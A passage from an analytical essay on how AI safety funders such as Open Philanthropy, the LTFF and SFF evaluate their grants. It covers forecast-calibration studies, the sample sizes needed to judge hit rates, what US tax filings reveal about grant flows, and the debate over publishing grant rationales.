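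Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote much of the organisation's internal guidance on forecasting, thought people can achieve calibration by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but that resolution requires research on each question. Staff usually spent seconds or minutes on a forecast. Prieto was unsure whether more effort would be worthwhile, given investigators' other work.

Surprisingly, forecasts about distant events were no less accurate than those about near ones. Prieto suggested that staff may avoid long-range questions that look too hard. Only 13 per cent of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead, so the study provides little evidence about AI safety grants that are meant to produce results over decades. In a quarter of the focus areas, which Prieto did not name, the forecasts did no better than assigning 50 per cent to every question.

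#### Who keeps the score

Investigators usually score their own forecasts, because they are in contact with the recipient. Prieto acknowledged that they might choose easy questions or resolve doubtful cases in their own favour without meaning to. This is especially likely when the outcome partly depends on the forecaster, as with one forecast that gave an 80 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. An investigator may also state a high probability to help persuade colleagues.

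Of the 1,345 forecasts that were due, staff had marked only 55 per cent as true or false. Many of the rest belonged to active grants awaiting a renewal decision, and recipients still being considered for more money may well have done better than those whose grants have ended. Prieto could not estimate how the missing scores affected the results. He also formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data and said readers should treat them as speculation.

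Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the grants were valuable. An investigator can correctly predict that a group will hire three senior staff, and the group can still achieve nothing. But the study tested hundreds of predictions written down in advance, which nothing else in the public record of these funders does. GiveWell later ran a similar test on 198 resolved forecasts, out of 660 it had made about its grants from 2021 to 2023. It judged its score reasonable, but thought it still had a lot of work to do to get the full benefit of forecasting.

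### Surveys that work backwards

Open Philanthropy has also surveyed people who work on catastrophic risks about what drew them to that work. Most evaluators start with a grant and look for its effects, but a survey like this can reveal influences that would not appear in any progress report, such as a video someone watched years before applying for a job.

Readers can't calculate a programme's success rate from the answers, because the survey leaves out people who attended the programme and then went into other work. Several programmes may also take credit for the same person. If a researcher credits a course, a book and a friend, but any two of them would have been enough to bring her into the field, the survey shows that all three mattered to her but not that she would have entered the field even if no funder had paid for the course.

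### Annual reviews

Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 mostly describes activity. The funder reported spending about $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents, and said that the US and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to test whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. This adoption is a real outcome, and better evidence than a list of papers. But the funder didn't report in the review how many benchmarks went unused, or how many it had expected to succeed.

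The review includes the training programme MATS because it now trains more than 100 people a year, one of whom had won a best paper award at a leading AI conference. To judge how much MATS contributed, a reader would need to know what such people do without it.

The review also covers setbacks: politicians showed less interest in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and an organised lobby against regulation had emerged. This passage could have been a retrospective if it had identified which policy grants looked worse as a result.

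It also quotes Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and calls that view "very prescient in hindsight". The field has moved in the direction he feared, but "at least 10 per cent" is compatible with almost any outcome, and the 20 years do not end until 2036. AI safety now looks like a good cause to have started funding early, but this does not show whether the funder picked the right organisations within it.

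Coefficient Giving introduced its chief executive's letter on 2025 as a more personal reflection, including on what a decade of grantmaking had taught it about "the compounding value of early bets". Ten years later, early bets that failed are harder to find than those that grew, and without the failures readers can't tell how often early bets succeed.

### Looks back that have not appeared

Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review of its 2017 OpenAI grant at the end of the grant's three years, but no published reassessment is known. It may have carried one out privately. It had already named the questions it would ask, so it could have answered them publicly without a new framework. Outsiders would probably like to see this grant reviewed more than any other.

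The forecast study also has no known update with more recent figures. As of March 2022, 1,448 forecasts were not yet due, and many must have come due since. Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2024 that its grantmaking staff still make and track predictions. It could therefore probably repeat the analysis with a much larger sample, and might be able to report AI separately.

The LTFF closed in 2026 without a known retrospective on its grants, and the closing notice from EA Funds doesn't assess the fund's track record. The notice says that funders have used the S-process to distribute over $100 million. SFF generally doesn't follow up on its recommendations and has published no known study of what that money achieved.

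Outside evaluators have not made up for the shortage of published retrospectives. Giving What We Can, whose evaluation of the LTFF lapsed with the fund, wanted to complete several new evaluations in 2026 of funders working on catastrophic risks. It approached eight candidates but could not evaluate as many as it wanted.

### Why small samples settle little

Such a study would face a statistical problem. Open Philanthropy describes its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the total impact and make up for many failures. The LTFF's managers thought in much the same way. These funders need to know how often their grants become hits, but that rate is hard to estimate because hits are rare.

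Suppose a critic believes that 5 per cent of a fund's grants become hits, while the managers believe the figure is 10 per cent. An evaluator checks *n* grants and counts the hits. If the critic is right, the share of hits in the sample will vary around 5 per cent with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ *n*). By the usual convention, the evaluator rejects the critic's figure if the result is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it, which would happen by chance about one time in 20. The evaluator also wants an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it if the managers are right. For that, the cut-off has to be 0.84 standard errors below 10 per cent, using the standard error that applies if their figure is correct. The gap of five percentage points must have room for both distances:

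0.05 = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ *n*) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ *n*)

Solving for *n* gives about 185 grants. With that many, the critic would expect about nine hits and the managers 18 or 19, and the evaluator would reject the critic's figure if there were 16 or more. Trying to reject the managers' figure instead would take about 238 grants. Comparing two funds with hit rates of 5 and 10 per cent would take about 435 grants from each.

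Sempere had 23 grants, among which the critic would expect about one hit and the managers about two. Finding exactly two hits would hardly help to decide between them, because it would happen 22 per cent of the time if the critic were right and 28 per cent of the time if the managers were. The 327 grants in the LTFF's 2023 report would be enough for the simpler test if someone could rate them all, but the 88 entries in SFF's 2025 table would not.

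The calculation also assumes that grants succeed or fail independently, but in AI safety many depend on the same idea. If a technique for interpreting language models turns out to be a dead end, twenty grants for work on it may fail together, and the evaluator learns much less than from twenty independent failures.

A hit rate may be the wrong thing to measure, because it ignores how much each hit is worth. A fund with five hits, one of them worth $100 million to the world, would do about ten times as much good as a fund with ten hits worth $1 million each, despite having half the hit rate. Commenters on Sempere's evaluation noticed this weakness in his scale. One pointed out that the table was consistent with a single grant having produced 99 per cent of the value, possibly even one he had rated a disappointment. Another wanted a category for grants that did vastly better than expected,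 since those would matter most.

This is why people could draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. A commenter thought the results were so good that the fund must have been too cautious.

#### Disagreement about what counts as a success

Hits can be hard to recognise, though the sample-size calculation assumes that everyone can do it. In the argument about the video game, several commenters compared it with an earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips, which reached more than 450,000 players in 11 days and, by most accounts, explained the ideas well. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of the paperclip game and concluded that even a very successful game has almost no lasting effect. Another knew several people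 who had discovered the ideas through it and guessed that it would have been worth a grant of more than $100,000. A third compared it to advertising, which companies pay for even though hardly anyone can name an advert that changed their mind.

More data might narrow that dispute, but the disagreement over the OpenAI grant is about values and strategy as well as facts. OpenAI became one of the leading developers, as Open Philanthropy had thought likely. Someone who thinks safety advocates need influence inside such companies could count this in the grant's favour, while someone who thinks the money helped to speed up a dangerous technology would count it against the grant.

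One commenter in the discussion of the video game suggested that funders label their long shots when they make the grants, so that nobody can later excuse an ordinary failure by calling it a long shot.

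## What US tax filings add

Funders publish retrospectives and grant rationales voluntarily. But charities pay or receive most AI safety grants, and US charities must file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that anyone may read. These returns come out late and contain little detail, but tax rules rather than the payer determine which grants appear, so outsiders can use them to check a voluntary listing. How much information they contain depends on the payer's legal form.

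### Who has to disclose what

A private foundation is a charity without broad public support, usually because one family or company supplies its money. It files Form 990-PF, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026) require it to make the return public with all schedules and attachments. The return lists each grant's recipient, amount and purpose, and the names of donors who gave at least $5,000 in the year.

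Public charities, which have many donors, file Form 990, which keeps more names private. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), a public charity names each US organisation that received more than $5,000 from it during the year. For individuals, it gives only the type of help, the number of people and the total amount. It reports foreign grants on another schedule, without the recipients' names, and can withhold its donors' names from the public copy. A 501(c)(4) organisation, a nonprofit that can lobby much more than a charity can, files the same form.

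| Who pays | US organisations | Individuals | Foreign organisations | The payer's own donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Named | Named | Named | Named from $5,000 |
| Public charity, including one that hosts donor-advised funds | Named above $5,000 a year | Number and total | Not named | Withheld |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Named above $5,000 a year | Number and total | Not named | Withheld |
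| Limited liability company (LLC) taxed as a private business | No public return | No public return | No public return | No public return |

The last row depends on who owns the LLC. If a foundation owns it outright and the IRS treats the two as one, the foundation includes the LLC's finances in its own return.

Small recipients disclose less. A nonprofit with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shorter form, according to *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page where the news organisation ProPublica republishes the foundation's returns. One with revenue under $50,000 only has to send the IRS an electronic postcard.

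Grant descriptions can also be very short. The IRS tells charities not to describe a grant's purpose in general terms such as "charitable" or "scientific", but the more specific descriptions it suggests include "general support".

### How long a grant takes to appear

Foundations and public charities have to file by the 15th day of the fifth month after their financial year ends. The IRS automatically grants a foundation a six-month extension if it applies in time and pays any tax due. Good Ventures Foundation, the main payer of Coefficient Giving's grants, ends its year on 30 June. Its *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 was therefore due on 15 November 2023, but it is dated 15 May 2024, the last day of the extension.

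| Date of payment | Age of the grant at the ordinary deadline | Age at the extended deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022, the first day of the year | 16½ months | 22½ months |
| 30 June 2023, the last day of the year | 4½ months | 10½ months |

The wait is slightly longer counting from the funder's decision. According to Coefficient Giving, the median time from approval to payment in 2024 was 22 days for US nonprofits and 50 days for US universities. If the funder approves a university grant at the end of May, the foundation may well pay it in July, and the grant then appears in the following year's return.

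Once the foundation has filed a return, anyone can ask to see it at the foundation's office, but most readers wait for the IRS to release a copy. In January 2026, the newest return on ProPublica's page covered the year ending June 2024, so readers there could not yet see a grant made 18 months earlier, in July 2024.

Tax returns are therefore little help in tracking recent grants. If Good Ventures Foundation paid FAR.AI its $28.7 million grant soon after September 2025, the payment may not become public until mid-May 2027. Coefficient Giving's database lists grants much sooner.

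The fines for filing late are too small to matter to a large foundation. The IRS charges $130 a day, up to $65,000 per return, and Good Ventures Foundation had revenue of $2.2 billion in the year to June 2023. But a foundation that fails to file for three consecutive years loses its tax exemption, and wilfully failing to file is a crime.

### What Good Ventures Foundation paid for

Good Ventures Foundation paid $320.9 million in grants that year. It listed recipients alphabetically, with no column for cause, so readers have to separate the AI grants from those for malaria research and chicken welfare. The table shows some payments that probably or certainly concern AI.

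| Recipient | Stated purpose | Paid, July 2022 to June 2023 | Approved for future payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation, a policy research institute (four payments) | General support | $26,666,667 | $23,833,333 |
| Georgetown University | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $17,890,000 | None |
| Center for AI Safety (two payments) | General support | $9,185,729 | None |
| Effective Ventures, in Britain and the US (four payments) | EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund | $5,870,000 | $650,000 |
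| Redwood Research | Co-working space | $3,000,000 | None |
| Rethink Priorities | Epoch's work on AI | $1,960,000 | None |
| Center for a New American Security | AI policy and governance | $1,533,869 | $3,282,841 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Lightcone project and team | $500,000 | None |

RAND studies many subjects besides AI, and the label "general support" in the compulsory tax return does not show which of them the $50.5 million in payments and commitments was for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's voluntary table is more specific about a much smaller recommendation in 2025, listing $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

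The return also gives several totals for the foundation's giving. Grants came to $369.4 million in its books, which count some commitments before it pays them, and it paid $320.9 million in cash. Its "charitable disbursements", the figure in ProPublica's summary, were $337.7 million because they include $16.7 million of operating and administrative costs. Comparing one of these totals with Coefficient Giving's database could therefore show a gap of tens of millions of dollars even if no grants are missing.

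#### Money that takes another route

The return covers only part of the giving that Coefficient Giving directs. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gives about $600 million a year on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. The foundation's charitable disbursements for the year to June 2024 were $377 million, according to ProPublica. If his estimate is right for that year, more than a third of the money came through other organizations.

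Besides its own grantmaking arm, Coefficient Giving names two public charities that host donor-advised funds, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Because the charity is the legal payer, its Schedule I should list any US recipient of more than $5,000. But Schedule I has no column for the donor who recommended the grant, so if an AI safety group appears there, readers can't tell whether the recommendation came from Moskovitz and Tuna or another account holder.

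Good Ventures Foundation reported no gifts that year to donor-advised funds over which it or its insiders had advisory rights. Any money the couple had in such funds must therefore have arrived some other way or in another year, and readers can't trace it through the foundation's payments.

The foundation also disclosed that it was under common control with the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) organisation. It reported no transfers to such organisations and no attempts to influence legislation, so any grants for lobbying would have to come from another organisation. The Action Fund's Form 990 should list US organisations that received more than $5,000 from it, but the public copy need not identify its donors.

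The staff who chose the grants are hard to identify from these filings. Good Ventures Foundation reported no employees paid more than $50,000. Its largest contractor, Philanthropic Services Corp, shared the foundation's address and received $14.4 million for "grant administration". Coefficient Giving LLC, then called Open Philanthropy, was not among the foundation's five highest-paid contractors. If it is taxed as a private business, it files no public return of its own.

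### Tracing one grant

Open Philanthropy's grant page records a 2023 grant of $2.96 million over two years to Lightcone Infrastructure, but Good Ventures Foundation's return for the year to June 2023 lists no payment to Lightcone of that amount or half of it. The only entry that mentions Lightcone is the $500,000 in the table, which went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation that was receiving money for the project.

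There are several possible explanations for the mismatches:

- **The name.** The grant page names the project, while the return names the legal recipient. By 2025 SFF was listing Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. as a recipient in its own right, so a reader might need the returns of two organisations.
- **The date.** The return ends halfway through 2023. If the foundation approved and paid the $2.96 million after June, it belongs in the next return.
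- **The payer.** A donor-advised fund or another body may have paid some or all of it.
- **The grant.** The $500,000 may belong to an earlier award. It has no grant number, so readers can match it only by name, amount and purpose.

The recipient's return would not show whether Good Ventures supplied the $500,000, because a public charity reports total contributions and can keep its donors' names private. If the Center for Applied Rationality reported several million dollars in contributions, readers would know only that the total could include the $500,000.

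Instalments create further mismatches. Suppose Larchfield Lab has become a US charity, and Good Ventures Foundation pays its $180,000 grant from March 2024 in two halves, in April 2024 and January 2025. Larchfield keeps its accounts by calendar year. If both file on the last day of their extensions, the grant leaves this trail:

| Record | What a reader finds | When |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's database | $180,000, March 2024 | Within a few months |
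| Foundation's return, year to June 2024 | $90,000 paid and $90,000 approved for future payment | May 2025 |
| Larchfield's return for 2024 | $180,000 or slightly less, within its total contributions and with no public donor name | November 2025 |
| Foundation's return, year to June 2025 | $90,000 paid | May 2026 |

Larchfield may report the whole grant in 2024, although half the money arrived in 2025. The IRS tells charities that use accrual accounting to report the present value of a grant due in future years, which can be slightly less than its face value (*Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)*, 2026). Adding up all the amounts in the foundation's two returns gives $270,000, because they list the second half of the grant twice, first as a commitment and then as a payment.

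The same feature can help trace real grants. The Center for a New American Security received $1,533,869, and the foundation had approved another $3,282,841 for the same stated purpose. If both amounts belong to one grant, the figure to search for in the funder's database is $4,816,710. Exact amounts are often the best way to match two records. Searching by the payer's name can mislead, because ProPublica's *Good Ventures* page covers a separate, older organisation, whose latest return there dates from October 2018.

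### The LTFF inside its parent charities

The LTFF had no tax return of its own because it was never a separate charity. Its grants were included in the accounts of its host charities, Effective Ventures and later the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures had a British and an American organisation, and only the American one files Form 990. An LTFF grant might be in either organisation's accounts, among grants from the charity's other programmes.

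Even the right return would show little about the many LTFF grants that went to individual researchers, because a public charity reports those only as a number of people and a total. The payout report for the 16 months to April 2023 lists most of the 327 grants one by one, so it is far more useful than any Form 990 could be. The fund could promise anonymity to individuals because the tax rules don't require their names. It could not have promised the same to a US organisation that received more than $5,000 from the fund's American host, because Schedule I would have to include the organisation's name.

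Payments into the fund are easier to find. Good Ventures Foundation reported four payments, totalling $5.87 million, for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism groups and similar projects, but it didn't report how the two funds divided the money. Bergal's statement that Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022 therefore remains the better source, even though it was voluntary.

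### Tallinn's gifts

Tallinn is an individual Estonian donor, so when he gives directly, there may be no US funder to file a return. A US charity that receives his money includes it in its total contributions and can leave his name off the public copy of its return. In that case, SFF's table is the only public record linking him to a particular amount.

This was less true before SFF existed, when the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity, made grants from Tallinn's donations. Its returns had to name the larger American organisations that received them. It later handed this work over, some of it to SFF.

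Whether a grant to a company appears in a public tax return can depend on who pays it. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation paid $4.25 million to Metaculus, the forecasting website, and marked it as a recipient that is not a public charity. The foundation had to list these payments and monitor how Metaculus used the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $750,000 for Metaculus in 2025. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a company, pays such grants, so probably neither company has to report the money in a public tax return.

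The same is probably true of the $667,000 for Ovelle Bio and of many grants to charities outside the United States. For example, Epistea, a Czech organisation, was due to receive $864,000 for three projects. It may have to file accounts in its own country, but a reader would need to know which country's register to search and would probably have to read the language.

### Fiscal sponsors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table includes $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI. The receiving charity is The Hack Foundation, better known as Hack Club, a network of coding clubs for teenagers that also sponsors outside projects. The fund says the foundation was also due to receive $149,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute. The foundation's tax return would include both sums in its total contributions, along with money for the coding clubs.

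Whether the institute's name appears there depends on its legal status. The IRS excludes from Schedule I any grants to affiliates that are not separate legal entities. If the institute is legally part of its sponsor, The Hack Foundation, the sponsor reports the institute's spending as its own salaries and expenses. If the institute is a separate US organisation, the sponsor should list what it passes on. A search of the returns for "AI Policy Institute" that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that the institute received no money.

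A sponsor's finances can also make the sponsor look better funded than it is. SFF recommended $2,508,000 in payments to Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025, but $1,197,000 of that was for four other projects:

| Money due to Lightcone Infrastructure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightcone's own work | $1,311,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 |
| Missing Measures | $338,000 |
| Research by John Wentworth | $258,000 |
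| Research by David Lorell | $230,000 |

Someone who saw only Lightcone's total contributions might think its own work received nearly twice as much support as SFF recommended. Ashgro, another sponsor, was due to receive about $1.6 million for eight entries in the table, one of which it shared with MIRI.

The payer's return sometimes names the sponsored project, as it does for Epoch, which received its 2022–23 money through Rethink Priorities. But Good Ventures Foundation also paid $463,693 to a sponsor called Players Philanthropy Fund for "work related to misalignment in language models" without naming the team. SFF's table is clearer because it lists both the project and the sponsor. However, SFF warns that some recommendations may never become grants and that sponsors may change, so the table can't prove that a payment took place.

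### Names without reasons

Tax law sometimes requires funders to disclose information they have chosen to withhold. Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individuals on its grant pages in 2023, but Good Ventures Foundation had to name nearly 200 recipients of scholarships or prizes in its return from May 2024, along with the amount each received. They include 25 people in its AI fellows programme, who received about $1.7 million in total.

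Some of these recipients' names were already public, and the foundation listed its own address instead of theirs. But anyone who relied on the grant page to keep their name private would have lost that privacy when the return was published. If a public charity had paid the same scholarships, its return would have shown only the number of recipients and the total amount paid. A recipient's privacy can therefore depend on which body pays, which Coefficient Giving's grants team decides with the recipient.

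The recipients' names help readers only a little in identifying conflicts of interest. A foundation must disclose any relationship between each individual recipient and its managers or major donors, and Good Ventures Foundation entered "none" throughout. This requirement covers people such as Moskovitz and Tuna, but not necessarily the Open Philanthropy staff who chose the recipients. The foundation could have correctly entered "none" even if an investigator had recommended a scholarship for a housemate.

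The return shows that Good Ventures Foundation paid Rethink Priorities $690,000 as a consultant in the same year that it gave the organisation $1.96 million for Epoch. A list of grants probably wouldn't show this connection. A critic assessing Rethink Priorities' independence would want to know about both payments, though this doesn't show that either was improper.

The form has no space to explain some other entries. The Future of Life Institute, which itself funds work on AI risk, contributed $161,864 to Good Ventures Foundation that year. This may have been money for a joint project or something more routine, but the foundation only had to report the donor and the amount. The foundation also reported $2.2 million returned from grants it had paid in earlier years, but not who returned the money or why.

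Neither form requires a funder to explain why it chose one recipient over another or what it expected the grant to achieve. The closest requirement is on Schedule I, where a charity only has to answer yes or no to whether it keeps records of the criteria it used to select grants.

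## The case for and against detailed public rationales

Tax forms don't require funders to explain their grants, so the public sees a funder's reasons only when the funder thinks they are worth writing up. Holden Karnofsky has argued both for and against publishing such explanations. In 2007, the year GiveWell began, he accused large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential of "mind-blowing arrogance". In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky (2017) recalled the remark and explained why he had come to see less benefit and more drawbacks in public explanation. He acknowledged that a sceptic could say he had valued openness as an outsider and valued it less once he could usually get information privately. He thought this was partly true, but that other reasons mattered more.

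In 2016 Karnofsky also gave up on "near-comprehensive" information sharing, which would let readers understand and criticise the reasoning behind every decision. He still thought it right for GiveWell, which exists to advise the public. But a funder can reject that standard and still write a page about each large grant. Several of the arguments against rationales are good reasons not to publish a thirty-page report, but they have little force against a five-paragraph one.

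### Who gains from public reasons

| Who gains | Premises | Conclusion | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors to a pooled fund | They let managers choose the grants. Results take years, so the managers' reasons are the best early evidence of their judgement | The fund should publish its reasons | A sample may be enough, and a single large donor can ask in private |
| Other funders | They consider the same projects. One funder's investigation can save the others work | A funder should publish what it learned | It can send its findings to those funders directly |
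| Critics, and through them the funder | Every investigator makes mistakes. Outsiders will notice some that colleagues missed | Publishing reasons will improve later grants | Outsiders rarely know enough to raise anything new |
| Applicants | They don't know what standard they have to meet. Reasons for past grants reveal it | Publishing reasons will prevent hopeless applications | Published criteria can do this more cheaply |
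| The grantmaker | People check their thinking more carefully when strangers will read it | Writing for the public leads to better decisions | It may also put staff off good grants that are hard to explain |

The donors' argument applies fully to the LTFF and its successor, but not to Tallinn, who takes part in the S-process himself, or to Moskovitz and Tuna, who can ask their staff anything. For a fund with one donor, the case for detailed public rationales has to be instead that other people would give better if they could read the reasons.

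Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare, accepted that argument in principle. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024 (Tremlett and Bollard, 2024), he said longer writeups would probably be worth writing if they could improve the donations of many individual donors. But he thought that few people would read them and that most of those readers could not move much money. This may be less true of AI safety in 2026, when the field expects billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Many of these donors will have no investigators of their own.

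Other funders and researchers have used what Open Philanthropy published. In comments on Karnofsky's 2017 essay, one reader said the published material had saved them months of duplicated work, and another said they began research on any new subject with its short reviews and interview notes. A third argued that a new organisation publishes largely to get feedback and build a reputation, while an established one gains less from publishing but has more to teach. Karnofsky had mostly counted benefits to the funder. However, these readers were praising research on whole subjects rather than explanations of single grants. A grant rationale is most useful to a funder considering the same recipient, which happens often in AI safety. MIRI, FAR.AI and Lightcone, for example, have all appeared in the records of both Open Philanthropy and SFF.

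#### Whether critics help

Karnofsky answered the critics' argument mainly from his own experience. After nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he could hardly think of a case where a comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed a view. He said the useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely and usually knew the staff. He allowed that the outside critics might sometimes be right and that the funder might be bad at learning from them.

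Karnofsky's readers doubted the conclusion he drew from this experience. One suggested that public writing is how strangers become well-informed insiders. Another added that anyone motivated enough to get in touch privately no longer counts as a member of the public, so public comments will look useless almost by definition. Karnofsky replied that this was a reason to publish enough to interest such people, but not a reason to explain everything.

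Another reader blamed vague writing for the silence that Karnofsky observed. Four recent posts the reader found vague had drawn one, one, six and eight comments, while three specific ones, on deworming and cage-free eggs, had drawn 14, 17 and 27. The reader chose which posts to compare, and the number of comments doesn't measure their quality. Still, errors are hard to find in a text that makes few definite claims, so Open Philanthropy's caution may have caused some of that silence.

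His experience is also a weaker guide to AI safety now. In 2016 most people who could criticise an AI safety grant probably already knew the funder's staff. MATS alone now trains more than 100 people a year, and Coefficient Giving's staff can't know them all.

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with partner organisations, according to a footnote in its essay on hits-based giving. Longer rationales would not help critics who look for conflicts of interest unless the funder also reversed that policy.

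#### Whether writing for the public improves decisions

Open Philanthropy's staff have given evidence for and against detailed public rationales. In a 2014 post on the challenges of transparency, first published on GiveWell's blog, Open Philanthropy said that much of the time its staff spent on public writeups went into refining and checking their thinking. Recipients who commented on drafts often corrected key points.

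Two years later, in the essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky feared the opposite effect, that staff might avoid a grant because its case was too complex to summarise easily in a public writeup. These might be the best grants, since a cause that is easy to explain to outsiders probably has other supporters already. Partly for this reason, he wanted staff to decide first and colleagues to write the public text afterwards.

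Drafting a rationale for publication may catch factual errors, but it may also discourage unusual judgements. AI safety funders have reason to fear the second effect, since many of their grants depend on speculative arguments. Still, Open Philanthropy publicly explained its particularly awkward grant to MIRI, and that explanation is among the most useful it has published. Funders can also get corrections from recipients without publishing, by showing them a draft and then keeping it private.

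### What public reasons cost

| Objection | Premises | Conclusion | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Clear writing takes hours of skilled work. Staff could use those hours to find better grants | The funder should explain less | An internal writeup often contains the reasons already |
| Private evidence | The case depends on confidential facts and expert judgement. Readers can't check either | A public version would be incomplete and unconvincing | Readers can still learn what kind of evidence the funder relied on |
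| Opponents | Some people want the project to fail. A rationale reveals its plans | The funder should keep its reasons private | Most research has no such opponents, and plans go out of date |
| Harm to recipients | Honest reasons include doubts. Employers and other funders will read them | A rationale can hurt the people the grant should help | A funder can leave out personal criticism and still explain the main risks |
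| Candour | Applicants and evaluators hold back when outsiders will read what they write | The funder will decide on worse information | It can keep a private text beside the public one |
| Petty objections | A short explanation has gaps. Readers attack them and demand answers | Each rationale creates more work and unfair criticism | The funder need not reply, and people also criticise unexplained grants |

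#### Time, when an internal writeup exists

To support the first objection, Karnofsky cited the more than 70 hours he had spent writing and revising two blog posts about AI risk, with help from many other people. But these posts explained why AI risk was an outstanding cause for philanthropists, and were not about particular grants. The 2016 policy kept explanations of causes and cut back on explanations of grants. Once the posts existed, a page about MIRI or OpenAI could link to them and cover only what was special about that grant. The 70 hours are therefore weak evidence of how long the next grant page would take to write.

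An internal writeup saves much of the drafting, but somebody still has to do the slow work of removing confidential material and agreeing on the wording with the recipient. In 2014 this negotiation sometimes took weeks or months, and a colleague who had not written the page usually checked its claims as well. Bollard also mentioned how long it takes to agree on acceptable language. A funder could shorten the negotiation by letting recipients correct facts but not opinions, although some recipients would then be less willing to cooperate.

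If turning an internal writeup into a public page takes ten hours, Coefficient Giving would have needed 2,260 hours for the 226 public AI safety grants it made in 2025, or about one and a quarter full-time jobs at 1,800 hours a year. Those grants were worth about $400 million, and the organisation had about 120 staff in 2024. The LTFF, which makes 200 or so grants a year, would need about 2,000 hours, more than half the working time of the two people EA Funds employed full-time in 2024. The objection that public writeups take too much staff time is therefore strong for the LTFF and weak for Coefficient Giving, which explained in 2025 that its early "radical transparency" had not scaled well. Writing time depends mainly on the number of grants, so it takes up a smaller share of the budget as grants get larger.

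#### Private evidence

AI safety funders rely on evidence that they can't easily publish. The MIRI decision depended on technical advisers' opinions, and a current grant might depend on a researcher's unannounced plan to leave an AI company. Karnofsky argued that as the gap grew between what his staff believed and what they could explain, writing took more work and became less valuable, because readers can't usefully criticise reasoning they see only part of.

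This assumes that a rationale has to persuade. In the 2014 post, the staff recalled a funder that didn't publish because its reasoning fell short of academic standards and might not seem credible. The staff chose instead to label their guesses as guesses. In his 2019 entry on Turner, Habryka similarly admitted relying on other researchers' enthusiasm.

#### Opponents, in policy and in technical research

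Karnofsky thought opponents were a particular problem for policy grants. The objection applies to a grant only if someone wants the project to fail and learns something from the rationale in time to act on it. Some AI policy work meets both conditions. For example, groups that lobby against AI regulation would benefit from knowing which legislators an advocacy group hoped to persuade before a vote.

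This objection seldom applies to technical research, so it doesn't justify leaving most technical grants unexplained. Researchers usually publish their results, and few people would benefit if a technique for interpreting language models failed. Exceptions include research on dangerous biology or on weaknesses in computer security. A developer that knew exactly how Larchfield Lab's test worked might also train a model to pass it. That would be a reason to keep the details of the test private, but the funder could still say that few groups build such tests and that Larchfield's lead researcher had done good work before.

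Karnofsky had a related worry that also applies to technical work. Some people might see a funder concerned about AI as alarmist and hostile to technology, while others might see it as obsessed with technology and overconfident. But both groups would be reacting to the cause, which the funder already defends in public, so leaving out the reasons for one grant does little to protect it.

### The Guardian's proposal

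Open Philanthropy used to publish recipients' applications by default, with their permission. As an example of the harm this did, Bollard said the meat industry had used the Guardian's application as evidence that the newspaper was biased and only wanted the money.

Open Philanthropy recommended $886,600 over two years for The Guardian's proposed series on factory farming, *Animals Farmed* (2017). It stated on the grant page that the newspaper would label the articles and that the funder would have no editorial control. The National Pork Producers Council (NPPC), an American trade body, attacked the series in *PLAY TO GET PAID*. It quoted the newspaper's pitch for a look at "modern factory farming and animal cruelty" and concluded that a left-leaning paper had accepted nearly a million dollars to disparage American farmers.

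The proposal contributed little to this attack. The grant page already described the subject in almost the same words, and NPPC's other points concerned the size of the grant and the funder's support for animal charities. NPPC did not quote the proposal's most damaging passage, in which the newspaper stated, before doing the reporting, that cruelty was present throughout modern animal farming.

The North Carolina Pork Council quoted the grant page, where Bollard hoped to "increase the salience" of farm animal welfare among influential journalists, policymakers and business leaders. The council presented this as proof of an influence campaign, with advocacy "disguised as journalism". This supports the case against rationales better than Bollard's own example does, because the council used the funder's own explanation of the grant's purpose.

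A third critic, the University of California, Davis blog GHG Guru, didn't need either document. It objected to a wealthy funder with an agenda paying for news coverage at all, though it acknowledged that the Guardian had been open about the money and had put a funding statement and the funder's logo on every article. A bare grant listing would have been enough for most of this criticism.

The funding continued after the criticism. Open Philanthropy's *theguardian.org — Journalism on Factory Farming and Animal Cruelty (2020)* records a $900,000 renewal, and Good Ventures' *theguardian.org* (2021) records a final $450,000, labelled as an exit grant. These payments don't show whether readers or farmers trusted the articles less, which would be a more serious harm than losing the funding.

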